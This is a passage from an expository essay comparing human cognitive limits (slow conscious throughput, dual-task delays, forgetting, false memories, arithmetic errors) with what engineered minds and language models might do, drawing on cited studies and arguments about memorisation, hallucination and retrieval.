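However, the ratio compares two different kinds of quantity. The typist's figure leaves out everything predictable in English, while the eye's figure is the most that the cones could transmit if each received an unrelated signal. In an ordinary scene, neighbouring cones receive much the same light. Zheng and Meister themselves estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate of about 10 million, which other researchers reached by recording from guinea pig retinas and scaling up to the human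 eye. Using that figure would shrink the ratio a hundredfold, but it would still be about a million.

### What the figure leaves out

Ten bits per second is a rate of output, and we can infer little from it about how much computation produces that output. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and chooses among 32 legal moves expresses at most five bits, which is less than a hundredth of a bit per second. In a very fast game, the same player might choose a move every second and express up to five bits per second, but the moves would be worse.

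The figure also depends on what counts as part of the task. Zheng and Meister treat two different keystrokes as different actions, but ignore how hard the typist strikes each key. They do this because measuring movements ever more finely would keep increasing the number of bits, and only a definite task provides a natural place to stop. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, gives the example of someone solving a Rubik's cube by hand. The solver makes only a few choices a second about which face to turn, and the estimate includes those choices but leaves out nearly all of the precise coordination of fingers, muscles, touch and sight that each turn requires.

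Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected to this omission when the estimate appeared. He told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. In 2025 he and J. A. Pruszynski published a comment in *Nature Neuroscience* entitled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, they accept that deliberate thinking seems to be this slow, but deny that the same is true of movements people control unconsciously. In their view, controlling movement engages most neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information a person processes.

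Zheng and Meister had already replied to a different objection about unconscious processing, that people store a great deal of visual detail without noticing it. They discuss kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning that restriction perfectly requires only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This does not answer the point about movement. But Zheng and Meister also distinguish an "outer brain", which handles senses and muscles at high rates, from an "inner brain", which makes the slow decisions. So they and their critics largely agree about deliberate thought, but still disagree about whether 10 bits per second fairly describes the whole person.

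It is harder to say whether people think faster than they can express their thoughts. Zheng and Meister regard the feeling of a much richer inner life as an illusion, in which people mistake being able to think any of a thousand things in the next second for thinking them all at once. Their evidence from memory contests shows that people take in information about as slowly as they put it out, but does not directly measure how fast they move from one idea to the next between the two. Jiang treats the speed of any such unexpressed thought as an open empirical question.

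Zheng and Meister also predict that machines will excel at any task people now perform, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". Their estimate of 10 bits per second does not support that prediction, because it measures the speed of output and not its quality. A program that prints English at 10,000 characters a second has a thousand times the typist's output, even if the text is bad. The estimate is more useful for raising the question of why the brain's many neurons support only one line of thought.

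A shortage of neurons does not convincingly explain why people follow one line of thought at a time. One simulated circuit with only 2,000 neurons makes simple perceptual decisions much as monkeys do, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. A fruit fly flies, navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, which is central to planning and decisions, has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister complains that psychologists who blame limited resources are "almost comically unspecific" about what the resource is.

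He and Zheng suggest that the earliest nervous systems may have served mainly to steer an animal towards food. An animal can be in only one place, so it needs to choose only one path. If human thought inherited its structure from that kind of steering, the limit would be a design fault that engineers would have no reason to reproduce. Their other suggestion, which Scientific American also reports, is that the neurons are busy switching rapidly between tasks. A driver, for example, glances from windscreen to mirror to speedometer and needs different information from each for a different purpose. Both ideas are speculative, and neither explains why some pairs of tasks, such as walking and talking, are much easier to combine than others.

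### Why the second answer comes late

The one-at-a-time limit appears even in very simple tasks. In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and says whether it is high or low, and soon afterwards sees a letter and presses the matching key. The person responds to the letter at normal speed if it appears well after the tone, but more slowly if it appears almost immediately, even though the two tasks use different senses and muscles. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

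The American psychologist Harold Pashler argued that the delay arises in a central stage, where the person chooses a response, and that this stage handles one decision at a time. Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds to perceive the stimulus, 200 to choose a response and 100 to carry it out, for a total of 400. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person has perceived it by 150 milliseconds after the tone, but is still choosing the response to the tone until 300. Only then can the person start choosing the response to the letter, so the key press comes at 600. That is 550 milliseconds after the letter appeared, 150 more than the task takes alone. If the letter had appeared 300 milliseconds after the tone, there would have been no delay.

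Experimenters can test this account by slowing either the perception of the letter or the choice of response. If they dim the letter so that it takes 80 milliseconds longer to perceive, the person finishes perceiving it at 230 milliseconds, which is still before the central stage is free, so the key press should come no later. If they make the response take 80 milliseconds longer to choose, the key press should come 80 milliseconds later. Pashler and others found roughly this pattern, which is good evidence that people can perceive one thing while deciding about another but have trouble making two decisions together. It does not prove that the central stage is strictly serial, because a stage that gave most of its capacity to the tone and only a little to the letter would produce very similar delays.

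Practice removes most of the delay for some pairs of tasks. In 1999 Mark Van Selst, Eric Ruthruff and James Johnston reported that 36 sessions of practice cut the delay from about 350 milliseconds to about 50. Two years later Eric Schumacher and colleagues found that, after only a few sessions, some people could do a visual and an auditory task together almost as quickly as either alone. They took this as evidence against a fixed central bottleneck.

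Other psychologists replied that the bottleneck might remain without having any visible effect. In the example above, if practice cuts the time needed to choose a response from 200 milliseconds to 50, the person finishes choosing the response to the tone at 150 milliseconds, exactly when the letter is ready. The two decisions no longer overlap, so neither is delayed. It is hard to tell from response times alone whether someone is making two decisions at once or in very quick succession.

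The choice of tasks also matters. Eliot Hazeltine, Ruthruff and Roger Remington had one group speak in response to sounds and press keys in response to pictures, while another group did the reverse. The two tasks interfered with each other more in the second group, and this interference persisted with practice. A single central stage that treated all decisions alike would not obviously produce this difference. The result suggests that two tasks interfere when they use related parts of the brain.

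These delays last only fractions of a second. They matter for reasoning because a long argument consists of many small decisions, and because practice helps only with tasks a person has practised. Fluid reasoning deals with new problems, whose steps people have had no chance to make automatic.

### Shared representations

Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and their colleagues at Princeton argue that people do one demanding thing at a time because their tasks use the same internal representations. In their view, this sharing helps people learn quickly, but attention has to keep the tasks apart to prevent mistakes. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) describes the two extreme ways a neural network could be organised.

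For example, a network that sees coloured shapes and can respond by speaking or pressing a key can learn four tasks: naming the colour, naming the shape, pressing a key for the colour and pressing a key for the shape. In the shared design, it has one group of units for colour and one for shape, and each group connects to both speech and the keys. As the network practises naming colours, its colour units get better at telling red from orange. When it later learns to press keys for colours, it can reuse those units and only has to learn which key goes with which colour.

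The network runs into trouble when it has to name the colour of a red square while pressing the key for its shape. The two tasks share no features or responses, but to do both, the network has to activate colour, shape, speech and the keys together, and its colour units also connect to the keys. If red means the left key and square means the right one, the colour units push towards the left key while the shape units push towards the right. The shape units also connect to speech, so they interfere with the spoken answer in the same way. The network can avoid both conflicts by doing one task and then the other.

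In the separate design, each of the four tasks has its own group of units. The network can do two tasks at once without conflict by activating the route from colour to speech and the route from shape to the keys, and leaving the other two off. But practice at naming colours no longer helps it press keys for colours, because that task has its own colour units, which start untrained. The number of groups also grows quickly. With ten kinds of feature and ten kinds of response, the separate design needs 100 groups, while the shared design needs ten. The binding problem involved a similar trade-off, since reusable codes helped a mind to generalise but made items easier to confuse.

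Even a little sharing between tasks can greatly reduce how many a network can perform at once. Suppose that any two tasks have a 10 per cent chance of interfering. Five tasks form ten pairs, so the chance that all five can run together is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Ten tasks form 45 pairs, and the chance falls below 1 per cent. This calculation does not depend on the size of the network. Sagiv and colleagues report that earlier mathematical work found something similar. The number of tasks a network can perform at once depended on how much they overlapped and hardly at all on the network's size. This would explain how a brain with billions of neurons could still be limited to one demanding task at a time.

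Simulations of artificial networks support both halves of the trade-off. In *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020), researchers varied the percentage of hidden units, those between input and output, that different tasks shared. Networks with more overlap learned faster but did worse when they had to perform tasks at the same time. Even networks with no overlap made some errors when multitasking, which the researchers traced to training on one task at a time.

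Whether sharing is worth this loss depends on how long a mind will use what it learns. Suppose one task comes up on half of all occasions and two tasks come up on the other half. Each task is worth one point, or half a point if it has to wait for the other. Once it has learned, a shared network averages 1.25 points per occasion, and a separate one averages 1.5. Suppose also that the shared network needs 200 occasions to learn and the separate one needs 400, and that neither scores anything before then. Over 1,000 occasions, the shared network scores 800 × 1.25 = 1,000 points and the separate one scores 600 × 1.5 = 900. Their totals are equal at 1,400 occasions, after which the separate network is ahead. Over 10,000 occasions, it scores 14,400 points and the shared network scores 12,250.

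Sagiv and colleagues analyse a more realistic version, in which learning is gradual and an ideal decision-maker has to estimate how fast it will learn. Over a wide range of conditions, it chose shared representations, accepting worse performance later in exchange for faster learning now. The researchers assumed, based on earlier simulations, that sharing speeds up learning, and they chose the shape of the learning curves for convenience. Their model shows that doing one thing at a time could be a sensible choice, but not that this is why the human brain works that way. The account does fit the way people learn a new skill slowly, with full attention, and can later combine it with other activities.

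### Would a machine have to take turns?

The trade-off also appears in artificial networks and doesn't depend on biology or the speed of neurons, so an engineered mind that learns in a similar way will face it too. It is much less restrictive for a machine, because a developer who trains a system once and runs it billions of times can justify a lot of extra training, which favours separate pathways for any task that comes up often. But nobody can train a separate pathway for a problem that nobody has met, so a single network would probably have to approach a new problem with shared representations, as people do.

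A simpler solution for a machine is to run several copies of the same network. Each copy can use its shared representations for a different task, and the copies do not interfere because they have no active units in common. The developer pays for more hardware but not for more training. This also suggests why the brain doesn't run many small networks in parallel, a question Zheng and Meister raise. Brains do repeat circuits that genes specify. The human retina has millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and each type recurs across the whole field of view. But what a person learns depends on the strengths of particular connections, and there is no known way for a brain to copy those into a fresh set of neurons, so a second circuit for algebra would have to learn algebra again. Software can copy what it has learned, which is the sort of difference needed to meet Bostrom and Sandberg's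 evolutionary optimality challenge.

How much time copies of a mind save by working in parallel depends on how much of the work they can divide. Amdahl's law, the formula for the speedup from parallel processors, applies to them too. Suppose a research project would take one mind 100 days, and 95 of those days consist of work that can be divided, such as testing separate hypotheses. The other five days consist of steps that each depend on the one before. A thousand copies would finish the divisible part in 0.095 days and the whole project in 5.095 days, about 20 times as fast as one mind. A million copies would still take just over five days. Finishing sooner would require faster copies or a way to divide the remaining steps.

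The law also leaves out the time that copies spend keeping up with each other. If every copy has to spend a hundredth of a day, or about a quarter of an hour, reading the findings of each copy, then n copies need 5 + 95/n + n/100 days. The project finishes soonest with about 97 copies, in just under seven days. A thousand copies would take 15 days, because each would spend ten of them reading. The copies could reduce the reading by sending short summaries, or by sending results only to those that need them, but they might then miss a connection between two findings that none of them had read together. A single mind that holds several lines of thought in view can notice how they bear on each other, so it has an ability that a group of copies following one line each may lack.

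People already divide work in this way, so a thousand copies should be compared with a large research institute, not with one scientist. Nobody has to train the copies one by one, and they can exchange information much faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits per second in every language that researchers have measured. Xie and Alanwar point out that this slow rate suits human listeners and that machines talking to each other need not keep to it. If each copy in the example could absorb another's findings in a hundredth of the time, the best number of copies would rise to about 975 and the project would take 5.2 days. But unlike the members of a mixed team, identical copies start with the same knowledge and the same mistaken assumptions, so an idea that one copy misses may not occur to any of the others.

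## Forgetting and false memories

A program can pass on everything it has learned because the computer holds an exact record of it. People have no such record, even of their own past. They forget much of what they learn within hours, and they sincerely remember things that never happened. An engineered mind that never lost or altered a memory would seem to have a clear advantage over people, unless forgetting is useful.

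### How quickly people forget

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus made the first careful measurements of forgetting in 1879 and 1880, with himself as the only subject. He memorised rows of 13 nonsense syllables, waited, and memorised them again. His measure, called savings, is the share of the original effort he avoided the second time. If a list takes 25 repetitions at first and 20 on relearning, the savings are 5/25, or 20 per cent. The measure can detect a memory even when the person can't recall anything from the list.

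In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment. Dros, then 22, spent about 70 hours learning and relearning lists of 104 syllables. The table gives the percentage savings for Ebbinghaus and Dros.

| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Dros |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58 | 47 |
| 1 hour | 44 | 37 |
| 9 hours | 36 | 28 |
| 1 day | 34 | 32 |
| 2 days | 28 | 23 |
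| 6 days | 25 | 17 |
| 31 days | 21 | 4 |

Both men lost more than half of their savings within the first hour, and the rest faded much more slowly. Dros's savings after a month were unusually low at 4 per cent, while two people in an earlier German replication still saved 20 and 26 per cent. Dros had to learn all his 31-day lists near the start, when he was learning faster, which makes his later relearning look worse. Correcting for this raises his figure to about 14 per cent, still below the others. His savings also rose slightly between nine hours and one day. Murre and Dros think this rise is probably real, and some psychologists attribute it to sleep.

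Four people are a small sample, and nonsense syllables are close to the hardest material to remember because they connect with nothing the learner knows. But the shape of the forgetting curve, steep at first and then nearly flat, is well established, and any theory of forgetting has to explain it.

### Words nobody said and pictures people did see

Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott published the best-known experiments on false memory in 1995, using a method that James Deese devised in the 1950s. Participants hear a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", in which every word is related to "sleep", but "sleep" itself never occurs. People recalled the missing word for about 40 per cent of the lists in the first experiment and 55 per cent in the second, which used longer lists. Many said they specifically remembered hearing it.

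These percentages do not measure how unreliable memory is in general, because Roediger and McDermott chose the lists to cause errors. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 such lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* and found that some led at least 60 per cent of people to recall the missing word, while others misled far fewer.

Human memory looks much better in an experiment reported in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008). Fourteen people looked at pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours. They then saw pairs of pictures and chose which picture in each pair they had seen before. They were right 92 per cent of the time when the other picture showed a new kind of object, 88 per cent when it showed a different object of the same kind, and 87 per cent when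 it showed the same object in a different state or pose.

Someone who remembered the relevant detail for about three quarters of the objects and guessed on the rest, with a 50 per cent chance of being right each time, would score 88 per cent. The participants did not know which objects would come up or which details would matter. Brady and colleagues warn that their results do not show anything like photographic memory.

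Psychologists distinguish storing information from retrieving it. These two experiments don't establish that people store nearly everything and merely have trouble retrieving it, because they differ in more than the kind of test. All 2,500 objects belonged to different categories, so they interfered with each other very little, whereas the words on Roediger and McDermott's lists were closely related. The Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* describes later work by Roy Shoval, Nurit Gronau and Tal Makovski, which found that this large capacity is not purely visual but depends on meaning. People also accept the missing word when they see it on a recognition test, so the error is not just a failure to find the right memory.

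Sometimes a memory survives but is hard to retrieve. *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment* reports that unfamiliar objects still influenced people's judgements about three weeks after they saw them, although they had difficulty consciously recalling the objects. In other cases it is unclear what has survived. If someone sees a stop sign in a film of a car accident and then answers a question that mentions a yield sign, they may later insist that they saw a yield sign. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, lists three explanations. The question may have overwritten the original memory, both versions may survive with the false one easier to reach, or the person may remember both and be confused about where each came from. A better search method would help only if the original memory survives.

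### A design fault or a useful feature?

In *Kluge* (2008), the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that the design of human memory is a kluge, a clumsy solution that works well enough. A computer gives each item an address and can fetch exactly what it stored, while people have to find memories through cues, such as a place, a smell or a related idea. Cues are quick and favour memories relevant to the situation. But they also bring up similar memories together, so a driver looking for today's parking space may walk to yesterday's. Marcus accepts the benefits of cues but thinks a better design could have provided them without the confusion. A web search engine, for example, finds pages by their content, though each page also has an exact address.

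Daniel Schacter, a psychologist at Harvard, takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Seven Sins of Memory* (2001), he argues that forgetting, confusion about sources, suggestibility and other errors are by-products of features of memory that usually serve people well. Someone who hears "bed, rest, tired, dream" and remembers that the list was about sleep has learned its most useful property. Relying on that general meaning can also lead them to falsely remember hearing the word "sleep". Schacter and his colleagues found that patients with amnesia remembered fewer of the words on such lists and also falsely recognised fewer of the related words that were not on them. If false memories came simply from a weak memory, the patients should have had more of them.

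Schacter also points out that people use memory to imagine the future. Someone planning a wedding combines pieces of several past events, which would be harder if memory kept each event separate. The same recombination can make a person remember being at a party they never attended. This is good evidence that the errors come from a useful process, but it does not show that an engineered mind using that process would have to make them. A mind that held both the gist and the exact list could use the gist when planning and the list when giving evidence in court. Marcus's search engine is a simple example of such a combination.

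### Forgetting what is unlikely to be needed

Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), explain the forgetting curve by looking at the environment instead of the brain. Searching a huge store of memories takes effort, so the best policy is to make the items a person is most likely to need the easiest to retrieve. If the chance of needing an item falls with time in the same way as memory does, forgetting may be a sensible response to that decline.

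They begin with the shape of the curve. Many people assume that forgetting is exponential, like radioactive decay, with the same fraction of what is left disappearing in each unit of time. Ebbinghaus's savings fell from 44 per cent after an hour to 34 per cent after a day. If they had kept falling at that rate, they would have been far below 1 per cent after 31 days, but he still saved 21 per cent. Anderson and Schooler fit his results with a power function instead:

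savings = 47.56 × T^(−0.126)

Here T is the delay in hours and savings are in per cent. The formula gives 36 per cent after nine hours, 25 after six days and 21 after 31 days, which match Ebbinghaus's figures. Each time the delay doubles, savings lose about 8 per cent of their value, so going from one hour to two has the same proportional effect as going from one month to two.

They then measured how often people need information, using words in *New York Times* headlines, words that adults said to children, and the senders of emails Anderson received between March 1985 and December 1989. Each word or name requires the reader or listener to remember what it refers to. For each source, they compared the chance that an item would appear on a given day with how recently and how often it had appeared. The chance fell with the time since the item's last appearance in the same way that memory declines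 over time, and it rose with how often the item had appeared, much as practice improves memory.

A simple example shows why the chance of needing something might fall quickly and then slowly. Suppose 100 names are in the news today. Fifty belong to brief stories, and half of those remaining drop out each day. The other fifty belong to lasting stories, and half of those remaining drop out each month. About 26 names disappear on the first day. After a week about 43 are left, nearly all from lasting stories, so only about one disappears on the eighth day.

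The two curves are impressively similar, but the similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging could also produce a forgetting curve without any adaptation. Murre and Dros point out that Ebbinghaus's curve averages over syllables he had learned to different degrees, since those at the beginning and end of a row are much easier. If weak memories fade quickly and strong ones slowly, their average will fall steeply and then level off, as it does for the names in the news. A later paper, *Recency and Context*, tested the theory's assumption that recency and context affect the chance of needing an item independently of each other. Four experiments on people contradicted this assumption, although the theory and the data on the environment together still accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in the results.

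If Anderson and Schooler are right, forgetting is reasonable for a human brain, but a machine that can search its memory with less effort should remember far more. In their account, a mind considers memories in order of how likely it is to need them, and stops when the effort of considering another, C, exceeds pG, where p is the chance of needing it and G is the gain from retrieving it. If retrieving a needed memory is worth 10 points and considering one takes 0.1 points of effort, the search should stop at memories with less than a 1 per cent chance of being needed. If considering one takes a thousandth as much effort, the search should continue down to a chance of 1 in 100,000.

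### Does forgetting help people to generalise?

In *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (2017), the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland (not the Frankland who studied the binding problem) go further and argue that memory exists to guide decisions, not to preserve the past. They say forgetting improves decisions by removing outdated information and by preventing overfitting, in which a learner treats accidental details of its examples as part of the general pattern. A child who has met three brown dogs and remembers each of them perfectly might hesitate to call a white one a dog.

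Richards and Frankland's evidence that forgetting helps when the world changes comes partly from mice. After mice had learned a task, researchers increased the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. The mice forgot more of the task and then found a conflicting one easier to learn. The case that forgetting helps prevent overfitting relies more on an analogy with artificial neural networks. Engineers often improve a network's performance on new examples by limiting how closely it can fit the old ones, for instance by keeping its connections weak. Richards and Frankland suggest that the weakening of connections in the brain has a similar effect.

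But a mind can keep old information without being misled by it. Suppose a bakery's bread was good on 8 of 10 visits last year and, since a new baker arrived, on 1 of 5. Someone who counts every visit equally expects good bread 60 per cent of the time. Someone who has forgotten last year expects it 20 per cent of the time, which is more accurate. A third person who remembers all 15 visits and when they happened can also expect it 20 per cent of the time, and can go back to 80 if the old baker returns. This requires a good way of weighting old information, which is harder than forgetting it.

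The same applies to overfitting. An engineer who limits how closely a network can fit its examples still has the examples, and may use them again to train a better network. Brady and colleagues suggest that a large store of detail could help people form abstract ideas, because they don't have to decide in advance which details will matter. If leaf shape turns out years later to distinguish two species, only someone who remembers the leaves can use it to tell apart the plants they saw. In 1995, James McClelland and colleagues published a theory that the brain already divides the work in this way, with the hippocampus quickly recording particular events while the cortex slowly learns what they have in common.

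### People with exceptional memories

If forgetting is necessary for good judgement, people who forget very little should have trouble. A few people have highly superior autobiographical memory, which means they can recall what they did on nearly any date since mid-childhood. When researchers can check the details, these people are right 97 per cent of the time. One woman, given the date 19 October 1987, said at once that it was a Monday, that the stock market had crashed and that the cellist Jacqueline du Pré had died.

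In *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013) gave several tests of false memory to 20 people with exceptional memories of their own lives and 38 other people. On lists like Roediger and McDermott's, both groups falsely recognised about 70 per cent of the missing words, but the people with exceptional memories correctly recognised 77 per cent of the words that were on the lists, compared with 65 per cent for the others. In another test, participants saw photographs of two crimes and then read accounts that contained six false details. The people with exceptional memories later chose an average of 2.65 of the false details, compared with 1.92 for the others. Participants were also asked about footage of the 2001 crash of United Flight 93. No such footage exists, but 20 per cent of the people with exceptional memories and 29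 per cent of the others said they had seen it.

Patihis told National Geographic that the small sample was not very important, because both groups clearly had false memories. This is a fair argument that exceptional memory does not make people immune to false memories. It is a less convincing argument that the two groups are equally susceptible, because with samples this small, their true rates on the word lists could easily differ by ten percentage points in either direction.

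These results count against the idea that false memories come from forgetting too much. They also support Schacter's view that people reconstruct their memories, since even people who remember their lives with remarkable accuracy still add related words and later suggestions to what they remember. They are less informative about Richards and Frankland's theory, because Patihis and colleagues did not test how well their participants generalised. The exceptional ability does not extend to ordinary laboratory memory tests, on which these people get average scores. *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, a systematic review, finds strong evidence that their extraordinary ability lies in retrieval, so they may store much the same amount as everyone else and be better at finding it.

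The most famous case of harm from too much memory is Solomon Shereshevsky. The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied him for about thirty years and described him in *The Mind of a Mnemonist*. Shereshevsky could repeat long tables of numbers years after seeing them. But Luria reports that Shereshevsky had trouble recognising faces, because expressions kept changing, and trouble following a story, because each word called up a vivid image. He also memorised a table of numbers as a set of images without noticing that the numbers followed a simple rule.

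This is what Richards and Frankland would predict, but the evidence comes from one man, described mainly by one admiring observer. Shereshevsky also had strong synaesthesia. Sounds made him experience colours, tastes and textures, which could have distracted him whether or not he forgot anything. As a professional memory performer, he had practised memorising things by turning them into images and had little reason to look for rules.

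### How much language models memorise

Language models offer a cleaner test than unusual people, because researchers can choose both the model's size and the material it learns. A language model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues separated what a model remembers about particular texts from what it learns about language in general. They first trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in predicting them had to come from memorisation. GPT-type models could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter.

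They then trained models on ordinary text. The models memorised more as the amount of text grew, until they reached roughly the capacity measured with random strings. Once the text exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less about each passage and began to generalise, becoming better at predicting passages they had never seen. At first sight, this strongly supports the view that a limited memory helps a mind to find patterns.

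At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold about 250 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, and each token carries roughly four bits of information once the predictable part is removed, the text contains about 60 trillion bits. The model can therefore memorise less than 0.5 per cent of the text exactly, and has to predict the rest from the general patterns it has learned.

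However, the amount of text matters as much as the size of the memory. Morris and colleagues' models began to generalise when the data exceeded their capacity, and a developer can reach that point with a larger model by using more data. A network that can memorise its data can also generalise. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks memorised all the labels. The same kinds of network generalised well when the labels were correct. In 2020 Vitaly Feldman argued that the best accuracy requires some memorisation, because many kinds of case are so rare that a learner may see only one example of each. For example, a doctor who has seen a disease only once must remember that patient to recognise the next one.

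### Why language models state falsehoods

Language models also produce fluent falsehoods, which developers call hallucinations. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that these have ordinary statistical causes. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them from its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training. The share that appears only once helps estimate how many birthdays the text leaves out, and the model has learned to write a plausible date whether or not the text included the right one.

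Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right averages 0.3 points, which is better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold, and subtracting more points for errors when the threshold is higher. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses three points, so the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, which is worse than the zero for abstaining.

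A model that invents a birthday resembles a person who falsely remembers hearing "sleep", since both fill a gap with something plausible. But Kalai and colleagues argue that generalising need not produce such falsehoods. They note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucination by replying "I don't know" to any question it could not answer with them. That program would be useless for most purposes. A more useful model would answer many more questions and decline those it is likely to get wrong, which requires a reliable estimate of its own uncertainty. People sometimes misjudge their uncertainty too, as when they distinctly remember hearing "sleep".

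### Would a worse memory improve AI models?

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early OpenAI employee, thinks that present models remember too much. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, from October 2025, he says that people memorise badly and so "we're forced to find patterns in a more general sense". Language models can recite a random sequence after seeing it once or twice in training, and he suspects that all this remembered text distracts them. He would like to remove most of a model's knowledge and keep what he calls a cognitive core, which could reason and solve problems but would look up facts. He guesses that a billion parameters could be enough, whereas the largest models have around a trillion.

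Karpathy has seen knowledge interfere with a model's work. When he wrote a small chatbot program that coordinated several processors in an unusual way, the coding models he tried kept replacing his method with the standard one. The standard method was so common in their training data that they could not adapt to his.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he has noticed the same problem with coding models, but he rejects the general conclusion. He agrees that extra knowledge makes a model more expensive to run. But he believes that knowledge is an essential part of thinking, and that better design should fix the cases where it gets in the way. He says that a version of himself with the same raw intelligence and far less knowledge would effectively be rather dumb. He also doubts Patel's comparison with young children, who learn languages easily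 but remember few events. He argues that children put enormous time into learning, that their genes probably make language easier, and that adults learn many things children cannot.

Mowshowitz accepts that there may be some balance. He says people with eidetic memories, who recall what they have seen in great detail, can struggle to benefit from them because their working memory is still small and they don't pick out what is worth remembering. On this view, an engineered mind could avoid the problem by improving working memory and filtering along with storage.

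The coding example fits Mowshowitz's view at least as well as Karpathy's. The models failed because they gave too much weight to a common method and too little to the program in front of them. Deleting the method would have solved the problem, but so would weighting the evidence better, as with the bakery. A programmer who had never heard of the standard method would also be worse at many other tasks. Karpathy concedes that a model needs some general knowledge, because if it has to look up everything, "you can't think in your head", so the two men differ mainly over how much. The best evidence for Karpathy would be a small core that reasons as well as the largest models across many subjects, but nobody has built one. His argument that models memorise too much of the internet's rubbish is stronger, but it supports better training data more than a worse memory.

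### Keeping exact records as well

Under Karpathy's proposal, the engineered mind could still search an archive for the facts it no longer carried, so its memory would differ from a human's. It would keep exact records separate from its general knowledge. In 2021 Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind built an early system of this kind, called RETRO, which looked up passages from a database of two trillion tokens while predicting text. It predicted a standard collection of texts about as well as GPT-3, a model with 25 times as many parameters. Part of the gain came from copying passages that closely matched the test texts, though copying exact records is one purpose of an archive.

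Storing the records is easy, so the main difficulty is finding the right one. If a billion records are in order and the mind knows the exact label of the one it wants, it can find it in about 30 steps, since each comparison halves the number of records left. But often it has only a vague idea of what would help and must search by meaning. Similar items then cause it the same difficulty they cause a person who searches by cues. Suppose a search wrongly accepts one irrelevant record in every 100,000. Searching a million records will return about ten false matches with each useful one, few enough for a reader to sort through, but searching a billion will return 10,000. The search has to become more selective as the archive grows, or the mind has to spend more time reading.

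The mind also has to know when to search. A person who half remembers a similar problem will look for it, but someone who has no memory of it won't think to, however good the archive. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing useful, a model whose training rewards guessing will still guess. An archive can supply the facts that people forget, but the mind needs enough general knowledge to recognise which of them are relevant to a new problem.

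## Mental arithmetic

People also rely on memory for simple arithmetic, and similar answers interfere with each other. This makes people slower and more error-prone than even a cheap calculator. Some writers take that gap as a sign of how far machines could surpass people at reasoning in general.

### How adults do simple sums

Young children work out 4 × 6 by counting or repeated addition. By about the fourth year of school, they start to retrieve such answers from memory, according to *Contribution of working memory in multiplication fact network in children may shift*. Adults retrieve most of them, but they are slower and make more mistakes when the numbers are larger, as in 9 × 8 compared with 2 × 3. Psychologists call this the problem-size effect.

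*Language does arithmetic* reports that even highly proficient adults make errors in multiplication, and that most of their wrong answers come from the times table of one of the two numbers. Asked for 3 × 6, someone may say 12, which is 3 × 4, or 24, which is 4 × 6. Closeness to the right answer also matters. A familiar wrong answer to 7 × 8 is 54, which is in neither times table but is the answer to 6 × 9 and only two away from 56.

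The psychologists Mark Ashcraft and Jamie Campbell explained these findings by how people retrieve answers. Ashcraft emphasised that children practise small problems more, which strengthens the link between those problems and their answers. Campbell emphasised interference from the answers to similar problems. *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* points out that the two explanations are compatible, because 8 × 6 can bring to mind 56 as well as 48, and less practice makes the right answer harder to pick out. In *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network in the solution of complex multiplication*, Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi (2025) say their earlier work showed that a single-digit multiplication problem automatically activates every other one that shares a digit with it. In the tables from 1 to 9, 7 × 8 shares a digit with 16 other problems.

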